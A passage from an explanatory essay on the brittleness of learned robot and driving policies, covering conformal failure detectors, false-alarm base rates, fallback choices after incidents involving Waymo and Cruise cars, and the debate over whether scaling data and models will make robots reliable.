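where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 attempts and α = 5%, k is 95, so the threshold is the 95th lowest score. The next ordinary attempt is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the ranking, and it sets off the alarm only if it lands in the top five. Its chance of doing so is therefore at most 5%. The argument requires no theory of what the scores measure or how they are distributed, which is why roboticists like it.

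The guarantee requires the new attempt to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the scores is equally likely. A novel situation breaks this assumption by definition, so the guarantee limits false alarms in ordinary conditions but does not establish what share of novel situations the detector will catch. If ordinary conditions drift, for example because the lamps over the belt slowly dim, even the limit on false alarms no longer holds.

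The failure is more serious when engineers use conformal prediction to put a margin around an answer. Suppose the errors in 99 test images show that the cup lies within 1.5 centimetres of its estimated position 95% of the time. Then someone knocks the camera 4 centimetres to one side. The cup is now nearly always outside the margin, but the program still reports 1.5 centimetres because it calculated the margin from images taken before the camera moved.

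*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) combines these ideas in FIPER, a failure detector for generative robot policies. FIPER computes two scores while the robot works. One measures how unfamiliar the observation is, using the policy's internal representation of the image. The other measures how widely the next action chunks vary when the policy generates several from different random noise. Conformal prediction on a small number of successful attempts sets both thresholds, so the method needs no recordings of failures. The alarm goes off only when both scores stay high over a short period. In five simulated and real environments, FIPER predicted failures earlier and more accurately than existing methods, and it was better at distinguishing actual failures from harmless novelty.

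Requiring both scores to be high makes sense because either can rise when nothing is wrong. New wallpaper raises the first, and a cup with two equally good grasps raises the second. But the requirement could also miss a known kind of failure, in which a policy confidently repeats a memorised movement, as some did in LIBERO-PRO. Such a policy may show little scatter, and then the alarm won't go off however strange the scene is.

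### Why most alarms are false

A detector can be accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose one episode in 1,000 is novel, and the detector catches 95% of the novel episodes and raises a false alarm on 2% of the others. In 100,000 episodes:

| | Episodes | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 100 | 95 |
| Ordinary | 99,900 | 1,998 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,093 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms (4.5%) are right. An arm that picks a cup every five seconds would raise about 14 false alarms an hour, and the person checking them will soon stop looking carefully.

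For half the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Conformal prediction needs at least 999 ordinary attempts to guarantee that rate, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list. A stricter threshold will also catch fewer of the novel episodes.

A second check is often the better solution. Suppose the arm responds to each alarm by checking again with a different camera, and the second detector is as accurate as the first and makes independent errors. Then 90 true alarms and 40 false ones remain, so 69% of the remaining alarms are correct, but the pair misses about 10 novel episodes in 100 instead of 5. Real detectors that share training data will not be fully independent, so the gain will be smaller. The second check could also be a general-purpose model that supervises the policy, although such models are poor at judging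 when to step in.

The 95% is also hard to verify. By the 3/n rule, a detector must catch 60 novel episodes without a miss to show that it misses no more than 5% of them. If one episode in 1,000 is novel, collecting those 60 takes about 60,000 episodes. Engineers usually stage the novelty instead, by moving cameras or adding strange objects, but this tests the detector only on surprises that someone anticipated.

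### What to do after an alarm

A fallback is the action a system takes when it classifies a situation as one it cannot handle. It can slow down, stop, hand over to a simpler controller or ask a person. Stopping is the usual choice for a robot arm, which can safely hold still for an hour if the conveyor belt also stops. A humanoid robot that cuts power to its motors falls over. To stop safely, it has to keep balancing while it crouches or sits down, which requires working sensors and a working controller just when the system has flagged them as possibly unreliable.

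A car can always brake, but it may stop somewhere dangerous. Understanding AI describes how a routing error in October 2025 sent a Waymo onto a freeway, although it was not cleared for freeway driving. It stopped in the right lane, just past an entrance ramp where there was no shoulder. Other drivers went round it for over two minutes. Then a car trying to pass hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. In another case, a teenager in Arizona got out of a moving Waymo, and the car ran onto his foot and stayed there for more than eight minutes.

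Moving on can be worse than staying stopped. In 2023, a car from Waymo's former competitor Cruise hit a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The car stopped, then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. Staying stopped would have been right for the Cruise car but was wrong for the one in Arizona. To tell the two cases apart, a car has to identify what is under its wheels.

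The choice also depends on whether ignoring an alarm would cause more harm than stopping, so a single rule won't suit every road. Suppose that, with the detector whose alarms are right 4.5% of the time, carrying on in a truly novel situation causes 100 units of harm on average. Ignoring an alarm then causes 4.5 units on average. If stopping on a quiet street causes 1 unit, the car should stop. If stopping in a freeway lane causes 10, it should slow down, leave the lane if it can and look again.

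Remote workers can supply judgment that a driving system lacks, but they can also make mistakes. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, says that the car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Waiting until the bus folded in its stop arms would have prevented the Waymo's violation, with only a short delay. Better detection would not have prevented it, because the car had been the first vehicle to stop, had flagged its uncertainty and had sent the right question.

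Operators can also keep a system out of situations it handles badly, as Waymo did with flood-prone roads and then with freeways. This requires no judgment from the car and is often the quickest remedy, but it works only for dangers that someone can foresee by place, time or weather. Operators can use a forecast to avoid heavy rain, but they can't predict where a patrol car will start holding back traffic.

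## Whether more data and larger models will remove the failures

Waymo updated its software for construction zones in June 2026, but by October its cars were driving into closed lanes again. An obvious remedy is to train a larger model, which would generalise better, on more kinds of closure. Some researchers argue that this can never be enough, because present techniques are inherently brittle. Others point to robots that already work in homes that were not in their training data, and to general-purpose models that within a few months became much better at controlling robots.

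### The argument for inherent brittleness

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Physical situations are too varied for anyone to list.
2. A learned policy is reliable only near its training data.
3. No dataset can cover all the variety.
4. Learned policies will therefore keep failing.

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that a larger training set alone cannot fix the mismatch between training and use, because real situations are heavy-tailed (new, rare cases always turn up) and the world keeps changing. A deployed model also learns essentially nothing from its surroundings, so people have to collect new data and rebuild it.

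One robot arm can't practice every combination of conditions it might meet. If the scene at the example belt can vary in ten ways, such as the lighting and the shape of the cup, and each has ten settings, there are 10 billion combinations. At five seconds per pick, the arm would need almost 1,600 years to try each one once. If a policy could learn each feature separately, it would need to see only 100 settings. Real policies fall somewhere in between. In LIBERO-Plus, combined changes did disproportionate harm, but π0.5 usually succeeded under each kind of change on its own.

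Whether the second premise is true depends on what "near" means. If a situation counts as near the training data whenever the policy succeeds in it, the premise is true by definition and can't be used to predict anything. If "near" is something measurable, such as how far an object is from its usual place, the premise fits some policies much better than others. Broader training can widen the range in which a policy works.

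For the third premise, suppose the second most common kind of situation at the belt occurs 1/4 as often as the most common, the third 1/9 as often, the fourth 1/16 as often, and so on without end. After n recorded picks, the chance that the next pick involves a kind of situation not in the recordings is about 0.7/√n.

| Recorded picks | Chance that the next is of a new kind | New kinds at 720 picks an hour |
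|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.7% | Five an hour |
| 1 million | 0.07% | One every 2 hours |
| 100 million | 0.007% | One every 20 hours |

More training data keeps making unfamiliar situations rarer, but it never covers them all. Making them ten times rarer takes a hundred times more data. One robot arm picking non-stop would need 16 years to record 100 million picks, while a hundred arms would need two months.

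The conclusion that failures will persist is therefore true but weak, because it also applies to people. Waymo's cars mishandle closed lanes, yet they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The premises don't establish the stronger conclusion that failures will stay too frequent for useful work. Whether that is true depends on how fast failures fall as data grows and how many failures are acceptable in a given job. The calculation also assumes that the mix of situations stays the same. If the factory changes its cups every year, some of the old recordings become less useful, so the second reason that Dupoux and colleagues give is harder to answer with data than the first.

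### Brooks on touch and LeCun on world models

Two critics argue that robots need a different kind of data or a different kind of model. Rodney Brooks objects to the data in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Brooks began building humanoid robots in 1992, and his current company makes wheeled robots for warehouses.

Learning from large datasets has worked for speech, images and text. Brooks argues that in each case engineers first built a stage that extracts the right information, such as filters that split sound into frequency bands. Nobody has an equivalent for touch, or an established way to record and replay it. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, but companies such as Figure and Tesla planned to teach their robots from video of people's hands, which doesn't record what those receptors sense. Brooks describes an experiment in which a person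 took seven seconds to pick up and light a match. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she took four times as long and fumbled repeatedly.

She did light it, though, so losing touch in her fingertips made the task slow and clumsy rather than impossible. She could also still feel forces through the rest of her hand, which a robot with only cameras cannot do.

*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) forecasts that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". Brooks is confident that companies are collecting the wrong data and training robots to learn the wrong thing. He also argues that learning may be the wrong approach altogether, but concedes that this argument may not hold up. His position is narrower than the claim that learned systems are inherently brittle, because a robot with good touch data might avoid the problem.

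Yann LeCun objects to the kind of model being used. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his argument that large language models are useful but will not lead to real intelligence, and says he left Meta to found AMI, a company that builds world models. AMI says that generative approaches work poorly on sensor data because much of it is unpredictable, so its own models learn abstract representations. For example, a video model has to predict every glint on a wet cup, whereas an abstract model could predict the cup's position and tilt and leave out the glints.

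Dupoux and colleagues also propose that the machine keep learning while in use. Their design combines learning by watching with learning by acting, and a controller switches between the two. They offer it as a roadmap, so it isn't yet evidence that the approach works better. Brooks is sceptical of much of the talk about world models, and calls it "wacky" to learn a world model from video games whose code already contains one.

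### How performance grows with data

The main evidence against the stronger conclusion comes from experiments that vary the training data and measure success in new places. *RoboPocket* (2026) and *HubEgo-100K* (2026) describe one by Hu and colleagues. Performance in new settings roughly followed a power law in the number of training environments and objects, so each doubling of variety brought a similar proportional improvement. More demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. Performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per environment-object pair (400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations for 8, 16 and 32 pairs). The policy trained on 32 pairs succeeded about 90% of the time with new objects in new environments.

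*HubEgo-100K* also describes an experiment that kept the amount of data fixed and varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104. Performance in unseen homes generally improved with more locations, and the model trained on 104 came close to one trained on the test homes. This is strong evidence that a robot can work in a place its training data doesn't include, even when the data covers only a tiny sample of all homes.

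But 90% success would still mean 72 dropped cups an hour on the example belt. Suppose the failure rate F falls with the number of environments N as

F = A × N^(−β)

where A and β are constants. If 32 environments give 10% failures and β is 0.5, reducing failures to 1% takes 3,200 environments, and 0.1% takes 320,000. If β is 1, it takes only 320 and 3,200. The exponent therefore decides whether more data is a practical remedy, and researchers have measured it over a fairly small range. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) reports on 76 policies for throwing away rubbish and fetching drinks. They generalised better as the number of training objects grew, but with diminishing gains, and the fitted curve held only approximately between 1 and 16 objects.

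Precise tasks need much more data. In *The Curse of Precision* (2026), the failure rate on three tasks, including inserting a peg, also fell as a power law. The researchers then measured how many demonstrations N a policy needs to reach a given success rate when the task allows an error of P:

log N = a + b / (P − c)

Here a, b and c are constants fitted to the results. Suppose c is 0.5 centimetres, and the arm needs 100 demonstrations for a margin of 2 centimetres and 1,000 for a margin of 1 centimetre. It would need about 32,000 for a margin of 0.75 centimetres, and no amount of data would be enough for 0.5 centimetres. Using a wider gripper might be cheaper than collecting 31,000 more demonstrations.

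Other results are less informative about reliability. *Mind to Hand* (2025) finds a predictable relationship between the amount of data and a robot model's loss (its error on recorded examples), but a lower loss doesn't guarantee that the robot will complete its task. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that existing scaling laws mostly describe training before deployment or extra computing during a task. They don't describe a robot that keeps learning on the job, so they don't show how well robots will cope with a changing world.

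### Holson's household challenges

In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published the "Humanoid Olympic Games", a list of 15 household tasks that robots could not yet do, such as using a key and hanging up an inside-out shirt. Brooks, who works with Holson, cited the tasks as evidence that robots were far from human dexterity.

Holson expected the hardest of the 15 tasks to take a year or a year and a half. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months. Its robots had no force sensors, but a camera near the fingers showed how the rubber pads and the object deformed, which gave the policy indirect information about force. Holson had thought that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensing, and now says cameras work much better than he expected. This is evidence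 against Brooks's claim that visual data cannot be enough, at least for these tasks.

The robots in Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) were far from reliable, with an average success rate of 52%. The company fine-tuned a model that already had broad robot training, using less than nine hours of new data for most tasks. A model trained on images and text but without the broad robot training succeeded at none of the tasks, so that training made new skills much easier to learn.

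The challenges test whether a robot can learn a task, but not whether it can still do the task after something changes. Holson warns that the same robot might fail with a different table, lamp or sock, and estimates that each step towards generality takes about ten times more data. Even so, the results led Holson to shorten the forecast for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. Holson has since released a harder set of challenges.

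### The Robot Intelligence Index

The most dramatic evidence of progress comes from the Robot Intelligence Index, which combines results from many robot benchmarks. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the relative capability of the best system rose more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous year.

The index gives each system a rating. If one system's rating is d points higher than another's, its odds of getting the higher score on the same benchmark are

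odds = 10^(d / 400)

On this rating scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. GPT-6.2 Astra is rated 2,051 and π0 about 1,250, so the odds are about 100 to 1 in favor of GPT-6.2 Astra. A ninefold gain in odds is about 380 points. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which appeared within eight days of each other, account for 281 of the recent points, while models built specifically for robots stayed on the slower trend.

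High odds of winning can reflect a small difference in success rate. If one arm picks up 52 cups in every 100 on each test and another picks up 50, the first wins every time although it is hardly more useful. Playground also gives figures that are easier to interpret. On five benchmarks it has followed since January 2025, it counts the tasks on which the leading system succeeds in at least four attempts out of five. These made up 17% of all the tasks in August 2025, 25% in August 2026 and 43% by that November, which is rapid progress but much less than ninefold.

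The leading system's odds of success on precision tasks also rose 21-fold in three months, after a year without measurable progress. In these tasks, a small error in movement can prevent an insertion, according to *RoboDojo* (2026), which presents one of the benchmarks. The gain suggests that the steep data requirement in *The Curse of Precision* may not apply to a general-purpose model that writes code and checks its work, because such a model doesn't learn each task from demonstrations.

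On the real robots of RoboDojo-RC, however, the best language model fully completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in computing. Playground projects that if the pace of improvement since September holds for a year, the best model will complete nine in ten, in about 3 minutes and for $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter. The faster projection has a weak basis because it extends three months of progress over a year, and two releases accounted for most of that progress.

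Language models that are better at writing code are usually better at controlling robots, but GPT-6.2 Astra scores 382 points higher on robot control than its coding scores predict. Playground believes that the developers trained their newest models specifically for robots, though public results can't confirm it. The jump in performance should carry over to unfamiliar settings if that training was broad, but some of it may disappear if the training resembled the benchmark tasks, as happened with models fine-tuned on LIBERO.

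The rating does not separate a system's performance before and after a change in conditions, so it doesn't measure brittleness. Any weaknesses in the underlying benchmarks also affect the rating. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes teams that volunteered to compare policies for RoboArena, a shared ranking, but often left their assigned comparisons unfinished. Playground sells evaluations of robot models, so it has a commercial interest in making such rankings look important. The direction of its findings is still credible, because Artificial Analysis' separate humanoid test also put GPT-6.2 Astra first and Claude Fable 5.2 second.

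### Robots at work in early 2026

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for Epoch AI, rated robots on 14 tasks in February.

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Commercial use | Picking and placing warehouse items; underwater inspection |
| Pilot projects | Delivering food; carrying people through buildings |
| Works in the lab | Sorting packages on a conveyor; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
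| Serious limits in the lab | Connecting computer cables; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
| Early research | Assembling furniture; cooking |

Robots were better at moving about than at handling objects because small errors matter less in movement. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room but not when it grasps a glass. Robots picked warehouse items with over 99% reliability because companies can arrange a warehouse around the robot. The task closest to the example belt was package sorting. A Figure humanoid sorted packages for an hour with about 95% accuracy, at roughly a quarter of a worker's speed.

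Most demonstrations showed a robot that engineers had fine-tuned for one task in one place, and few developers measured how well the skill transferred. A warehouse operator may not need it to transfer, but homeowners will, since they won't want to retrain a robot whenever they buy new pans. Developers mainly tested transfer on laundry and tidying. Physical Intelligence's π0.6 folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and π0.5 tidied bedrooms in homes outside its training data, though it often failed on the first try.

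Evidence of transfer has grown since February, with π0.7's range of skills, Tang and colleagues' trials on an unfamiliar robot and GPT-6 Astra's success with Robocurve's bottles. Models still cannot do whole jobs with a robot body, such as those in Robots' Last Exam. These are all tests rather than deployments, and getting from one to the other can take a long time. Brooks wrote in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026) that making a technology work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than making it work at first.

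### Engineered parts and simpler surroundings

Engineers can build hybrid systems instead of waiting for better models or giving up on learning. These systems use learning where rules are hard to write and conventional software where the physics is well understood. The Delft racing drone, for example, paired a learned policy with conventional position estimates that could withstand damaged images. A general-purpose model can also supervise a robot policy, although Anthropic found that this helped only with tasks the policy could not do alone.

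A hybrid can limit the damage in an unfamiliar situation even when it doesn't recognise the situation as unfamiliar. If conventional software caps the gripper's force, an error by the policy can still make the robot drop a cup but not crush it. Such limits work only for dangers that engineers can define using reliable measurements. A rule against entering closed lanes, for example, doesn't help if the car fails to detect the closure.

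Another option is to change the surroundings so that the robot has fewer situations to handle. Brooks points out that suction grippers have improved much more than robot hands over the past eight years. A suction cup bends to fit the object, and packaging companies choose plastics that it won't tear. On the example belt, a curtain that blocks low sun would raise the brittle arm's average from 93.5% to 95% without new training. A gripper with a margin of 4 centimetres instead of 2 would raise the delay the arm can tolerate from 100 to 200 milliseconds.

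These changes often cost less than another hundredfold increase in data, but they require control over the site. A factory can hang a curtain, but a robotaxi company can't decide how the police close a road. A robot that needs special packaging and fixed lighting is also less general than the humanoids that their makers hope will do any manual job.

### Results that would count against each side

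A general robot policy that worked reliably in hundreds of unprepared homes or factories without retraining would seriously weaken the strong claim of inherent brittleness. Someone other than the developer would have to choose the sites and count every failure and rescue. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 independent tasks without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 0.1%. One success in a new home, or a video of it, would show very little. Newman notes in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026) that a demonstration video may show the only success in 100 attempts.

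Brooks's forecast would be wrong if, before 2036, robots that learned from cameras alone handled small objects in paid work about as quickly and reliably as people. "Pathetic" is hard to measure, but lighting a match in seven seconds would be a reasonable test. LeCun's position would look weaker if generative models kept improving on real robots in new places, and stronger if AMI's models clearly outperformed them with the same data and computing.

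The case for more data and larger models would be weaker if failure rates in new places levelled off while training data kept growing, or if benchmark ratings kept rising but robots at work needed rescuing just as often. An earlier test will come in November 2027. The best model should then complete about nine in ten of RoboDojo-RC's hardest tasks if the recent pace holds, or about a quarter if progress returns to the two-year trend.
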